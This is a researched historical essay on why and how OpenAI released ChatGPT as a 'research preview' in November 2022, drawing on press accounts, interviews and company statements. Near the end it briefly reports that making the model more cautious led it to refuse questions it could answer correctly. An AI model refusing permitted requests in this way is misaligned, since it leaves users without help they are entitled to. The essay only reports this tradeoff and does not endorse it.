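# OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT as a "low-key research preview" in November 2022

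## What OpenAI planned, and what it released instead

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022. It was free for anyone to use and was described as a "research preview", meaning a public trial to gather feedback. More than a million people tried it within five days. Until two weeks before the launch, OpenAI had planned to release a stronger language model, GPT-4, in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let the public try it. In mid-November, its executives told staff to release a chatbot first, running on the older GPT-3.5. GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023.

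### The company in 2022

A group that included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Donations did not cover the cost of training large models, so in 2019 the laboratory set up a commercial arm that could take investors' money, with a cap on their returns. The nonprofit's board of directors kept control of the whole organization. Karen Hao, a journalist who has long reported on the company, told Hendrix (2023) in *The Saga at OpenAI* that the founders needed capital but still wanted a nonprofit to govern the technology.

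By 2022 Altman was chief executive and Brockman president. About 300 people worked at OpenAI according to Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Fortune, 2023), or about 375 by Altman's own count, quoted in Kevin Roose's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* (The New York Times, 2023). Microsoft, the main investor, had put in $1 billion in 2019 and a further $2 billion that became public only in January 2023. For 2022, OpenAI projected revenue of just under $30 million and a net loss of $544.5 million, according to company documents that Kahn saw. OpenAI sold software developers access to its language models through an API, which let them build the models into other programs, and had pitched none of the models to the general public.

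The most relevant rival here was Anthropic, a company of about 50 people founded by former OpenAI staff. By the summer of 2022 it had a working chatbot called Claude and was keeping it private (Singh, *Anthropic*, 2026).

### What ChatGPT consisted of

ChatGPT consisted of a language model and a chat interface, the web page where people typed to it. A language model is a neural network that learns from a vast body of text which words are likely to come next, and it writes by continuing the text it is given. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, wrote fluently but often didn't produce what the user had asked for. ChatGPT's underlying model came from an updated version, GPT-3.5, and finished training in early 2022. OpenAI then turned it into a chatbot through a further round of training known as fine-tuning.

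OpenAI (2022) described that round in its launch post. First, human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with older training data, recast as dialogue, and trained GPT-3.5 to imitate the result. Next, trainers talked with the chatbot. OpenAI picked some of its messages at random, had the model write several alternatives to each, and asked the trainers to rank them. It used the rankings to build a second model, the reward model, which scored answers roughly as a trainer would. Finally, it adjusted the chatbot to get higher scores, using Proximal Policy Optimization, an algorithm that limits how much the model can change at each step. OpenAI ran this process several times. The general method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

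The trainers' preferences shaped ChatGPT in ways nobody had specified. Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on making models do what users want, gave an example in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an oral history for MIT Technology Review (Heaven, 2023). ChatGPT often opened replies with a reminder that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The developers had not put this habit in, but human raters had ranked such replies highly. In its launch post, OpenAI listed overuse of that phrase among the system's known faults, along with wordiness, which it attributed to trainers who preferred longer answers.

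Little of this was new in November 2022. In January OpenAI had released InstructGPT, which it had trained in much the same way to follow written instructions. Liam Fedus, one of ChatGPT's developers, told Heaven that the two started from the same language model, and that the team had added conversational data and "tuned the training process a bit". John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who worked on the chatbot, said that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference in raw capability between ChatGPT and its predecessors. Leike said developers had been able to use the same basic models through the API for almost a year. On launch day, VentureBeat treated ChatGPT as another GPT-3.5 model and covered it alongside davinci-003, a related model that OpenAI had also trained with RLHF.

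The way people could use the model had changed. They could ask a question, object to the answer and ask again, without writing code or learning how to phrase a prompt. Schulman thought the model was also better at inferring what a user wanted, and Fedus said the conversational data had turned out to have a large effect. These are the builders' own judgements, given after the product had succeeded. In one respect they do run against the builders' interest, since a company with a very popular product has little reason to insist that the technology was a year old.

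### How the chatbot came about

The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, published in December 2024, traces the idea for ChatGPT to WebGPT, a December 2021 project in which a version of GPT searched the internet and wrote answers from what it found. WebGPT's conversational interface gave the team the idea of building a similar one for GPT-3.5. According to Kahn's report, researchers also wanted to improve their models by reinforcement learning, which needs a steady supply of feedback. Conversation provides that feedback because the user's next message often shows whether the last answer was good. Work on what became ChatGPT started in early 2022.

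At least two groups inside OpenAI were working on something like ChatGPT. Employees had begun a "super-assistant" that would run on the company's most advanced models, according to four people who spoke to Reuters for *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), while Schulman worked separately on a chat interface. In the book *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao divides the work slightly differently, crediting Schulman with the chat-tuned model and the "Superassistant" team with the interface. In both accounts, the released product combined work from more than one group.

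Brockman told Kahn that early testers had not taken to the chatbot because they did not know what to talk to it about. He said OpenAI then turned to expert bots for particular professions, which failed partly because it lacked suitable training data. Forbes reported in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that Altman and colleagues shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 in favour of such specialised tools, then reversed course in November. Schulman, however, told Heaven that the testers had used earlier versions for a few months and liked them. The Verge's interviewees also recalled that OpenAI debated whether to narrow the product to meetings, writing or coding, and that Schulman argued for keeping it general.

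By Brockman's account, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November had been out of favour shortly before. Roose's column similarly describes executives deciding to "dust off" and update an unreleased bot.

### The plan for GPT-4

Through 2022, OpenAI worked mainly on GPT-4. Three people with knowledge of the company told Roose that the model was nearly ready after months of testing and adjustment, and that the company planned to release it in early 2023 with a few chatbots that would let users try it. Four sources told Reuters that officials had at one point considered launching the chat-based assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

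Some OpenAI staff wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was more capable than the model ChatGPT launched with, and release something more polished. According to The Verge, OpenAI was already developing features for GPT-4 such as web browsing and a tool for running code. A year after the release, Brockman wrote in a post that Business Insider quoted that the team had expected the "real moment of excitement" to come with GPT-4.

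This also helps reconcile the accounts of a shelved chatbot with those of a chatbot due in March. The shelved bot ran on GPT-3.5, while the assistant OpenAI was considering for March was to appear with GPT-4. If the sources are describing these two different things, both accounts can be right, and OpenAI decided in November to release the older bot instead of waiting for the newer one. No source says exactly this, but none contradicts it.

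### Thirteen days in November

In mid-November, an executive announced, by Roose's account, that OpenAI would release a chatbot called "Chat with GPT-3.5", free to the public, in two weeks. Some employees were confused because they had spent the year preparing for GPT-4. One of Reuters' sources remembered the message as "we got to ship this in two weeks". The reasons for the change included worry about rivals and, according to Reuters, rumours about Anthropic in particular. Those reasons are disputed, as is who made the final decision.

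Roose counts thirteen days from the decision to the launch, which would place the decision on Thursday 17 November. The Verge reports that "just two weeks" were left in the month, which points to about the same date. Excluding weekends, Thanksgiving on the 24th and the Friday after it, the staff had about seven working days before launch day, counting the day of the order. The Verge reports that the team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans. The schedule was possible only because most of the system already existed. Christina Kim, a researcher on the project, told The Verge that the team had built much of it beforehand and spent the sprint largely looking for ways it could go wrong.

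The name also changed late. Nick Turley, later the head of product for ChatGPT, remembered the switch from "Chat with GPT-3.5" to "ChatGPT" as a split-second decision, and has since wondered whether plain "Chat" would have been better. The earlier name identified the model, and anyone who followed the field would have understood from it that the model was not GPT-4.

On Wednesday 30 November OpenAI published its post, Altman announced the chatbot on Twitter, and the site opened. Outsiders were already waiting for GPT-4, and VentureBeat's headline that day mentioned rumours about it. In late January Kahn reported that GPT-4 was in testing and might arrive very soon. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023, and paying subscribers could use it in ChatGPT the same day.

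OpenAI therefore postponed pairing its chatbot with GPT-4 but did not drop the plan. There is no sign that the order delayed GPT-4 itself, which came out in "early 2023," as Roose's sources had described, and in the month that Reuters' sources named. The chatbot's public release moved earlier, to 104 days before GPT-4 came out. Its model was no stronger than those developers could already pay to use, so the November decision mainly brought forward a way of using GPT-3.5, and an audience for it, rather than any new ability.

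### The accounts and what they rest on

No single document records the decision. The history comes from journalists, whose access varied widely. Roose and Reuters relied on anonymous sources. Anonymity protects people who contradict their employer, but it leaves readers unable to judge what those people were in a position to know. Heaven and The Verge spoke on the record with OpenAI's builders, who were discussing a success with the company's consent. Konrad and Cai sat in on a meeting at OpenAI's office before writing *The A.I. Era Begins Right Now* (2023) for Forbes. Hao and Charlie Warzel drew on ten current and former employees for their Atlantic article, *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), and Hao later interviewed far more people for *Empire of AI*.

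There are fewer independent sources than accounts. Fortune and Forbes both quote Brockman, and MIT Technology Review and The Verge both quote Fedus. Hao contributed to two of the accounts. On the worry about competitors, The Verge cites The New York Times rather than its own sources. Reuters' four unnamed sources may include some of the three who spoke to Roose more than three years earlier, but nobody outside the two newsrooms can tell.

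| Account | Date | Author | Sources on the launch | Did OpenAI cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune | January 2023 | Kahn | Brockman and other named executives; unnamed former staff; company documents | Yes |
| The New York Times | February 2023 | Roose | Three unnamed people on the GPT-4 plan and the change; other unnamed current and former staff | No; it declined to comment or provide interviews |
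| Forbes | February 2023 | Konrad and Cai | Brockman, by name; a visit to the office | Yes |
| MIT Technology Review | March 2023 | Heaven | Four named staff: Agarwal, Fedus, Leike, Schulman | Yes |
| The Atlantic | November 2023 | Hao and Warzel | Ten current and former employees | Unclear |
| The Verge | December 2024 | Kylie Robison | Four named staff: Choudhry, Fedus, Kim, Turley | Yes |
| *Empire of AI* | May 2025 | Hao | About 260 people, over 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff | No |
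| Reuters | June 2026 | Reuters staff | Four unnamed people | It declined to comment on the rivalry with Anthropic's chief; Schulman did not reply |

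## Why OpenAI did not wait for GPT-4

The usual explanation for the November decision is that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out to beat Anthropic. For this to be true, OpenAI's leaders must have believed that Anthropic was about to launch, and that belief must have led them to hurry the release. The explanation could hold even if Anthropic had no such plans, since OpenAI's leaders could have acted on a false rumour.

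### The worry about rivals

Roose first reported in February 2023 that, according to his sources, some of OpenAI's top executives feared "rival companies" might upstage them by releasing chatbots before GPT-4 came out. He did not name the companies, and his column mentions Anthropic without connecting it to the launch. Nine months later, Hao and Warzel wrote in The Atlantic that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot had spread inside OpenAI in the autumn of 2022, before its leaders ordered the launch. In June 2026, four sources told Reuters that the rumours spurred Altman in mid-November, and that he immediately directed staff to get a competing product ready as fast as they could.

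Each account of Anthropic's role in the decision has been more specific than the last, which is a reason for some caution. By June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to sell shares to the public, and Reuters was writing about the feud between them. People looking back from that point could easily overstate Anthropic's role in 2022. But The Atlantic had named Anthropic in 2023, when it was still far behind OpenAI, so such hindsight can't explain the whole story.

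Anthropic, though small, also bothered OpenAI's leaders for a personal reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of research until late 2020, when he and several colleagues left to start Anthropic with a promise to put safety first. According to Reuters, many OpenAI employees saw the departure as a rebuke of Altman's approach.

Reuters's sources said OpenAI had learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, while Roose's sources said executives thought a rival might release one before GPT-4. Neither group said the executives believed Anthropic had set a launch date, but they could worry without one, because GPT-4 was months away and a rival could release a chatbot at any time before then. Reuters does not report how the rumours reached OpenAI or what detail they contained. There is good evidence that some of OpenAI's leaders feared coming second, but none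 that they had solid information about a launch.

### What Anthropic was doing with Claude

Anthropic did have a chatbot, as rumoured. It had trained the first version of Claude in early 2022, months before OpenAI changed its plan. But Hao writes in *Empire of AI* that Anthropic had no imminent plan to release it. Consistent with that, Anthropic formally introduced Claude only in March 2023, after a few partners, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, had tested it for months.

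Anthropic has given two reasons for delaying Claude's release. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company wrote that it had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it to the public, and that it was now deploying the model because the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. Amodei has since put more weight on the danger of a race. He said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had feared setting off an "arms race" that would leave too little time for safety work, and that holding Claude back had been "very commercially expensive" (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*, 2026).

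The two reasons are compatible, and Singh describes a debate inside Anthropic in summer 2022 about the second. Some employees argued that a successful Claude would push other laboratories to rush out their own chatbots, with less testing each time. Amodei shared enough of that fear to hold the model back. When a Time reporter asked him about the decision two years later, he said only, "I suspect it was the right thing to do."

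Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic, and most of it dates from after ChatGPT's success, which made the restraint look both costly and far-sighted. The company also has an interest in the story. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares, presents its unusual ownership structure to investors as consistent with a commitment to safety. Singh writes that the founders have told investors they are prepared to repeat one decision, apparently the decision to hold back a model. A company that small also had more ordinary reasons not to run a free public service, such as the cost of computing. Still, Anthropic did hold Claude back, whatever its motives were.

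OpenAI's executives were therefore reacting to a product that Anthropic had built but probably was not about to launch. If Anthropic meant to wait until others had released something comparable, as its 2023 essay suggests, OpenAI could have kept to its plan and still been first with GPT-4. But OpenAI could not be sure of that in November, and Google or another company might have launched a product in the meantime.

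### Other reasons for an early release

People at OpenAI have also given reasons unrelated to rivals. According to Roose, executives reasoned that releasing an old model quickly would bring in feedback to help improve the new one. Hao and Warzel report that Altman and others gave staff this reason at the time, and that it fit OpenAI's general policy of releasing technology gradually so that people could get used to it. Fedus and Kim told The Verge that Schulman and Altman both thought it was important to get AI into people's hands quickly.

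Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, gave CNBC a similar account in December 2023. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*, he recalled that Altman strongly favored "just trying it" and thought there was something important and personal about exchanging text with a model.

These reasons seem genuine. Turley remembered planning to release the chatbot, go home for the holiday, and come back to see what people wanted from an AI assistant. Within weeks of the launch, the team was changing ChatGPT in response to user feedback, for example about overlong answers.

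But the same reasons had applied all year. Anyone at OpenAI who wanted feedback, or wanted the public to get used to chatbots, could have argued for a release in September, yet according to Forbes the company shelved the chatbot that autumn. Feedback for GPT-4 did have a deadline, because it would lose most of its value once GPT-4 was out. That could explain why OpenAI preferred November to February, but it is a poor explanation for two weeks' notice across Thanksgiving. Turley told The Verge that he would certainly not have wanted to ship just before a holiday if he had known how big the launch would be. News of a competitor explains the hurry better than any other reason on record.

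Meanwhile the case for waiting had grown stronger. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped earlier in the year, and Galactica, another Meta system, had just gone offline after three days because it produced false research. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference that year and attracted almost no interest. Members of the team considered chatbots a backwater of machine learning with no successful precedent, and some employees expected the public to find a two-year-old model boring. OpenAI's leaders still became keener on the product in November, which suggests that they were not judging it only on its merits.

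Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea of a race. Lightcap recalled that OpenAI had few spare graphics processors, the chips that run such models, and that it saw itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. A company that expected to win a large consumer market within two weeks would presumably have set aside more capacity. But Roose's sources said executives feared being upstaged, which is a worry about reputation as much as about customers. OpenAI could lose standing with researchers, investors and the press if former colleagues brought out a good chatbot first, and even a small, free release would prevent that.

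The choice of GPT-3.5 does not show whether OpenAI mainly wanted to beat a rival or to learn from users, because it fits both motives. GPT-3.5 was the only model OpenAI could release before a rival moved, and the only one whose users could teach the company anything in time for GPT-4. Most likely, the rumours settled the timing, while the wish for feedback and early use made the release seem worthwhile to people who might have resisted it if the only aim had been to beat a rival. Without the rumours, OpenAI would probably have kept to its plan and introduced its chatbot with GPT-4. This is an inference from the timing and from what anonymous people remember. A dated message from an executive giving the reason would be much better evidence, but none has come to light.

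### Who made the decision

The accounts disagree about who decided to launch ChatGPT. Reuters' sources said Altman gave the order after hearing the rumours. In The Verge, Fedus and Kim say Schulman had the deciding vote, and the article credits him with the "final call" to launch on the last day of November. Roose wrote that "top executives" had changed their minds. Altman told Bloomberg in January 2025 that others in the company had objected that ChatGPT was not ready, and that this was one of the rare times he had simply insisted.

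Lightcap described a slower decision. He said the executive team spent an entire meeting, some weeks before the launch, discussing whether to release the chatbot at all. This was unusual, he said, because Altman likes to move quickly from topic to topic. "It was a debate", he told CNBC, and people were not sure that the release was the right thing to do or worth the company's time.

These accounts are mostly consistent, given what each person was in a position to see. Lightcap describes the executives' discussion. Fedus and Kim worked on the chatbot, and would have seen Schulman push for its release and settle the date. The people who spoke to Reuters remembered an order from above. Plausibly, the executives argued over the release, Altman supported it, and Schulman, who had wanted it all along, decided that the system could go out on 30 November. The dates allow this. If OpenAI made the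 decision on about 17 November, a meeting "weeks before" the launch could have been where it decided, or an earlier one that left the matter open.

Two points remain hard to reconcile. Reuters' word "immediately" does not fit easily with a long debate among executives, unless the debate came before the rumours and the rumours ended it. And Schulman cannot have had the deciding vote on whether to launch if Altman insisted on launching over his colleagues' objections. On the second point, Altman's role as chief executive is stronger evidence than anyone's recollection. In every account that mentions his view, he favoured launching, and a cofounder who agreed with him could decide the matter only if Altman let him. However, Altman was claiming credit for a famous success, and Fedus and Kim had no obvious reason to give that credit to Schulman, who had left for Anthropic by the time The Verge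 published their account. Schulman's own account of those two weeks would be useful, but he did not respond to Reuters.

### Restraint as a signal

In their October 2023 paper *Decoding Intentions*, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner drew a lesson from the two companies' choices. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where Toner worked, published the paper. She was also on OpenAI's board, which made the comparison awkward for the company.

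The paper is about how governments and companies can show others that they mean what they say. It relies on the idea of a costly signal, a statement or action for which the sender will pay a price, in money, reputation or political standing, if it fails to follow through. The paper describes four ways of making a signal costly:

- tying hands, by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break;
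- sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start;
- installment costs, which the sender goes on paying in the future;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays at the outset but can later recover.

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner treat Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude as an installment cost. Every month that Anthropic kept the model private, it gave up users, revenue and attention. They argue that by waiting until another company had released something similar, Anthropic showed that it wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

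Going without publicity hurt Anthropic at a bad time. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed nineteen days before ChatGPT came out, had led Anthropic's largest recent funding round, of $580 million. Reuters reports that Anthropic then spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. It did catch up, reporting revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026.

It is harder to see how the delay worked as a signal. A signal needs a recipient, and in 2022 Anthropic had not told the public that Claude existed or that it was holding the model back. It had also made no promise that it could be punished for breaking. People at OpenAI did hear about Claude, but they seem to have concluded that a competitor was preparing to launch. Anthropic's employees had feared that releasing Claude would make other laboratories hurry, and reporting by Reuters and The Atlantic suggests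 that Claude had that effect on OpenAI even while it was secret. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner write more generally that officials may misread signals when they lack context, and that how a capability is revealed matters as well as whether it is. If Anthropic had said publicly in the summer of 2022 that it had a chatbot and would not be the first to release one, it might have reassured OpenAI, but the statement might also have started the race by itself.

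The other half of the argument is about ChatGPT's effect on other companies, mainly Google. Roose reported that Google declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT, sped up many of its AI products, and had more than a dozen AI tools in progress by February 2023. Baidu, the Chinese search company, was preparing a similar chatbot for March. This is good evidence that ChatGPT made other companies move faster, but the evidence that they cut corners is weaker. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner point to a "green lane" that Google set up to get products through its internal reviews more quickly. A shorter review gives less time to find faults, but it does not show that Google released something it would otherwise have stopped. The paper says the release "appeared" to spur corner-cutting, which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

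Defenders of OpenAI can reply that the race was coming anyway, because a GPT-4 chatbot was due within months and would have alarmed Google at least as much. On this view, the November decision brought the race forward but did not cause it. The reply is strong, and it also counts against Reuters' suggestion that the AI boom might have spread more slowly without the two companies' rivalry, since the delay would have been short.

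This argument assumes that the March chatbots would have caught on as ChatGPT did, which nobody can know. As far as the accounts show, OpenAI had not settled on a free, general-purpose chatbot for the March launch. A few months also matter to a company trying to test a product properly. If ChatGPT had not come out in November, Google would have had those months to work without a code red. But it would have faced GPT-4 with no warning, and might have hurried even more.

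## What "low-key research preview" meant, and how many users OpenAI expected

OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a minor release. Executives told staff that it was a "low-key research preview", not a product launch, Hao and Warzel reported in The Atlantic. OpenAI's public post of 30 November used the terms "research preview" and "research release", without "low-key". Altman's announcement on Twitter, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) on his blog, described ChatGPT as "an early demo of what's possible" with many limitations, and as "very much a research release". In the same thread, Altman predicted that language interfaces were "going to be a big deal".

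### What the label was for

OpenAI wanted feedback, and "research" here meant learning from what users did. Its post said users could flag bad answers on the page itself and report cases where the content filter had blocked something harmless or missed something harmful. The company was particularly interested in harmful answers that people might get without trying to provoke them. It also ran a feedback contest with prizes of up to $500 in API credits, an idea taken partly from "bug bounties", in which companies pay outsiders to report faults. OpenAI announced no particular study or end date, but it said it would apply the lessons to more capable systems.

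In Stratechery's 2026 *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said he had also thought of ChatGPT as a way to get the serving infrastructure working before GPT-4 arrived in March 2023. He said this more than three years after the launch, but even a modest public trial would have suited that purpose, because it would have given the servers and software some months of real traffic.

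The label also lowered expectations. Fedus told Heaven that the team "didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance", which was fair for a model so similar to models already on sale.

The label also gave OpenAI an excuse for the chatbot's faults. Fedus later told The Verge that ChatGPT "couldn't even do arithmetic", and Kim said that it made things up. OpenAI's post listed false but plausible answers as the first limitation, and explained that they were hard to fix because training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer correctly. This warning helped users, but it left them to check the answers, and many of the people who tried ChatGPT would never have read the post. Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the remaining risks "felt fine" for a research preview, so the label influenced the company's judgement as well as the public's.

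### How long the label was accurate

The description "low-key research preview" was mostly true at launch. ChatGPT was free to anyone with an OpenAI account, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* presented it as a test. OpenAI publicized it only through the launch post and Altman's tweets. The company also reused an interface it had built earlier that year for a demonstration to Bill Gates, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). "Preview" was less apt, because OpenAI had already tried the chatbot on small groups and was now opening the site to everyone at once.

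In the post, OpenAI also offered free use only "during the research preview", a hint that it would later charge. Kahn reported that the company opened a waiting list for paid access in mid-January. At the start of February it announced ChatGPT Plus, a $20-a-month subscription that gave users priority when the service was busy. Altman had put the computing cost at "single-digit cents" per conversation, which Roose estimated at millions of dollars a week.

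February is the most sensible date for the end of the preview, because OpenAI was then charging for reliable access and so was selling a product. It could still say that users of the free version were trying out a preview. A month later, after OpenAI had also offered ChatGPT's model to developers, Agarwal told Heaven that "ChatGPT is a product now that we have the API". Meanwhile, the phrase "low-key research preview" had become a joke inside the company. Employees printed it on laptop stickers, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2023) quoted.

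### Why insiders expected little

The failures of BlenderBot and Galactica, and the indifference of the audience at Microsoft Build, had given OpenAI's staff reasons to doubt chatbots in general. They also had a reason to doubt ChatGPT in particular, because they already had a newer model. Brockman told Stratechery that GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, and that whenever the company has a new model, "all we see is just flaws in the previous one". He called his failure to foresee that people would love GPT-3.5 "my prediction error". The public had no GPT-4 to compare it with, and most people had never used a GPT-3 model either. Agarwal similarly told Heaven that staff who work on the models all day forget how surprising they can be to others.

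Early testing did little to change their minds. The team gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Turley emailed each of them daily to ask how it was going. Fedus, who did not have exact figures, remembered that about 10 percent, or roughly five people, used it daily. Two of them, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day, Kim told The Verge. Brockman remembered a separate or larger group of about 200 testers, whom OpenAI had to pay to use the chatbot.

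Brockman and Fedus drew different conclusions from the testing. Brockman told Forbes in early 2023 that "none of us were that enamored by it" and that nobody had thought it "really useful". Kahn quotes him as unsure that the release would work at all. Fedus told Heaven that any general-purpose chatbot was unlikely to succeed, but that the private beta had given the team confidence that people "might really enjoy" this one.

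Both can be right about the testers. If most of them hardly used ChatGPT and a few used it constantly, an executive looking at the average would see a failure, while someone close to the test would notice the few. Brockman now gives a similar account, saying that anyone who "really dug in" could see signs of demand, but that from a distance the product did not seem to have found its market. His "none of us" was too broad, though, because Schulman told Heaven that he had expected ChatGPT to gain a following, if a much smaller one than it got.

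The tests could not have shown how fast ChatGPT would spread, because they measured whether people OpenAI had invited, reminded or paid kept using it, not whether strangers would show it to one another. After the launch, Schulman's Twitter feed filled with screenshots of conversations. Three months later, Leike said the team still did not understand why ChatGPT had gone viral.

### The forecasts

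Several accounts record what employees predicted before the launch. In *Empire of AI*, Hao reports guesses from a few thousand to tens of thousands of users by the weekend, and says that OpenAI prepared server capacity for 100,000. The Verge describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most answers fell between 10,000 and 50,000. The Atlantic describes a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman predicted "no more than one tweet thread with 5k likes" at team drinks on the eve of the launch, according to a New York Times article quoted by the blog New Savanna (2023).

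On 5 December, five days after the launch, Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had "just crossed 1 million users" (quoted in The AI Daily Brief's *Happy Birthday ChatGPT!*, 2023).

| Forecast | Period | Reported by | How many times larger one million was |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand to tens of thousands of users | By the first weekend | Hao | About ten to several hundred |
| 10,000 to 50,000 users, in most answers to the Slack poll | Not given | The Verge | 20 to 100 |
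| 100,000 users, the highest bet | First week | Hao and Warzel | 10 |
| Server capacity for 100,000 users | Not given | Hao | 10 |

These comparisons are rough. A million people had signed up after five days, so even the highest bet for the first week was too low by more than a factor of ten. The weekend guesses covered slightly less than five days, so their error looks a little larger than it was. If the people answering the Slack poll were estimating a total over several months, their guesses were off by much more.

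The poll and the betting pool may also have been the same event, remembered differently. However, someone in the Slack discussion suggested a million users, which colleagues called wildly optimistic, whereas nobody in the betting pool guessed more than 100,000. The person who suggested a million may have done so in passing, without placing a bet.

### Thirty million users or a hundred million

Two very different figures circulated for how many users ChatGPT had after two months. Roose, citing two people with knowledge of the figures, reported more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. In the same week, Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) cited the Swiss bank UBS's estimate of 100 million monthly active users in January. UBS based this estimate on data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates website traffic, which showed an average of 13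 million different visitors a day.

To estimate monthly users from daily visitors, UBS had to account for repeat visits. Thirteen million visitors a day over the 31 days of January comes to about 400 million visits, counting each person once a day. That traffic would mean 100 million users if people visited on an average of four days, but only about 30 million, which is Roose's number, if they visited on an average of 13.

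Different assumptions about return visits could therefore explain the gap in users, but not the gap in traffic. Carr's *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, written for Similarweb, put the site at 25 million visits a day in the last week or so of January, five times the number Roose's sources gave. The sources' figures might have been out of date, since Carr found that traffic had grown by 3.4 percent a day over the past month, but at that rate the site would already have had about nine million visits a day a month earlier, still more than the sources gave. Similarweb may also have counted people who saw only the notice that ChatGPT was at capacity, whom OpenAI would not have counted as users, or its estimate may have been too high.

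Willison, commenting on Roose's column in February 2023, thought 30 million was the much more reliable figure because Similarweb works partly from data collected by browser extensions. Similarweb warns that its data include estimates and extrapolations. Roose's sources probably had access to OpenAI's own counts, but they were anonymous, and he does not say whether "users" meant everyone who had ever signed up or only those active that month. Thirty million is the better figure for people known to have used ChatGPT, while 100 million is an outside estimate of its monthly audience. The larger number has still become the usual one. The New York Times, which had published Roose's figure, wrote in December 2023 that users had passed 100 million within a few weeks. Forbes gave a third estimate, "5 million-plus", in its February 2023 article *The A.I. Era Begins Right Now*.

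Whether the figure is 30 million or 100 million matters little for judging the forecasts, because both are hundreds of times larger than anything in the usual range of the Slack poll.

### Whether the low expectations were sincere

At an event for venture investors in mid-January 2023, Altman said he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", meaning about a tenth of the attention and, as Tech Monitor reported, a tenth of the users. He did not say which user count he had in mind. A tenth of the one million users from the first five days is 100,000, which matches the highest bet and the server capacity. A tenth of the 30 million users in late January is three million, far more than any forecast on record.

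Altman also said he was "genuinely confused" that ChatGPT had surprised people. GPT-3 had been available for nearly three years, he believed people would want to use such models through dialogue, and he had waited about ten months for someone outside OpenAI to build a chatbot on them. So he expected more from chat as a way of using AI than many of his staff did, but he did not expect this release to be a sensation.

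Once ChatGPT had become a hit, Altman tried to keep its growth quiet. In December, days after the announcement that it had a million users, Brockman tweeted that it had two million. Altman asked him to delete the tweet and told him that advertising such rapid growth was unwise, according to two people who saw the exchange and spoke to Roose. Others told Roose that Altman feared a backlash from regulators and inflated hopes for later models. On Twitter, Altman called ChatGPT "incredibly limited" and warned people not to rely on it for anything important. His caution may be one reason the best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth came from a bank rather than from OpenAI.

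OpenAI had not prepared for millions of users, which suggests that its modesty about the release was sincere, though a sceptic could read the deleted tweet as a sign that it was a pose. Besides the shortage of graphics processors that Lightcap recalled, the login system could not handle so many users, and the code running the model was inefficient even though OpenAI's researchers already had a faster version, Brockman told Stratechery. Engineers took computing power from other projects, and Forbes reported that the company moved some of the load to the supercomputer it used for training. Kahn also raised the suspicion that OpenAI timed the release to help it raise money, which the company denied.

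The guesses in the Slack poll and the betting pool were also made among colleagues, so there was no public audience to impress. That makes them better evidence of what OpenAI expected than Altman's January remark, which he made after he had begun playing down the chatbot's growth.

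## Whether ChatGPT was ready, and who was told

Altman has said that colleagues objected in November 2022 that ChatGPT was not ready, and that he insisted on releasing it anyway. The people who built it thought it was ready enough for a small public trial. They had used the same training methods before, and Heaven writes that they therefore prepared ChatGPT as they had prepared earlier models and considered the same standard sufficient.

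### What OpenAI tested

Leike described some additional red teaming, in which "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model" and outside groups did the same. OpenAI also gave trusted users early access and collected their comments. Schulman worried most about the model's tendency to make things up. But InstructGPT and other models with the same fault were already in public use, so he reasoned that ChatGPT could be released if it did better than those models. Before the launch, the team confirmed that it seemed "a bit more factual and safe", in Schulman's words, "according to our limited evaluations".

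OpenAI sounded more confident in its launch post, which credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". That claim and Schulman's may refer to different comparisons. Schulman was comparing ChatGPT with models that included InstructGPT, which had already been trained with RLHF, while the post seems to describe the overall effect of RLHF. The post gave no scores, so readers could not tell how large either improvement was.

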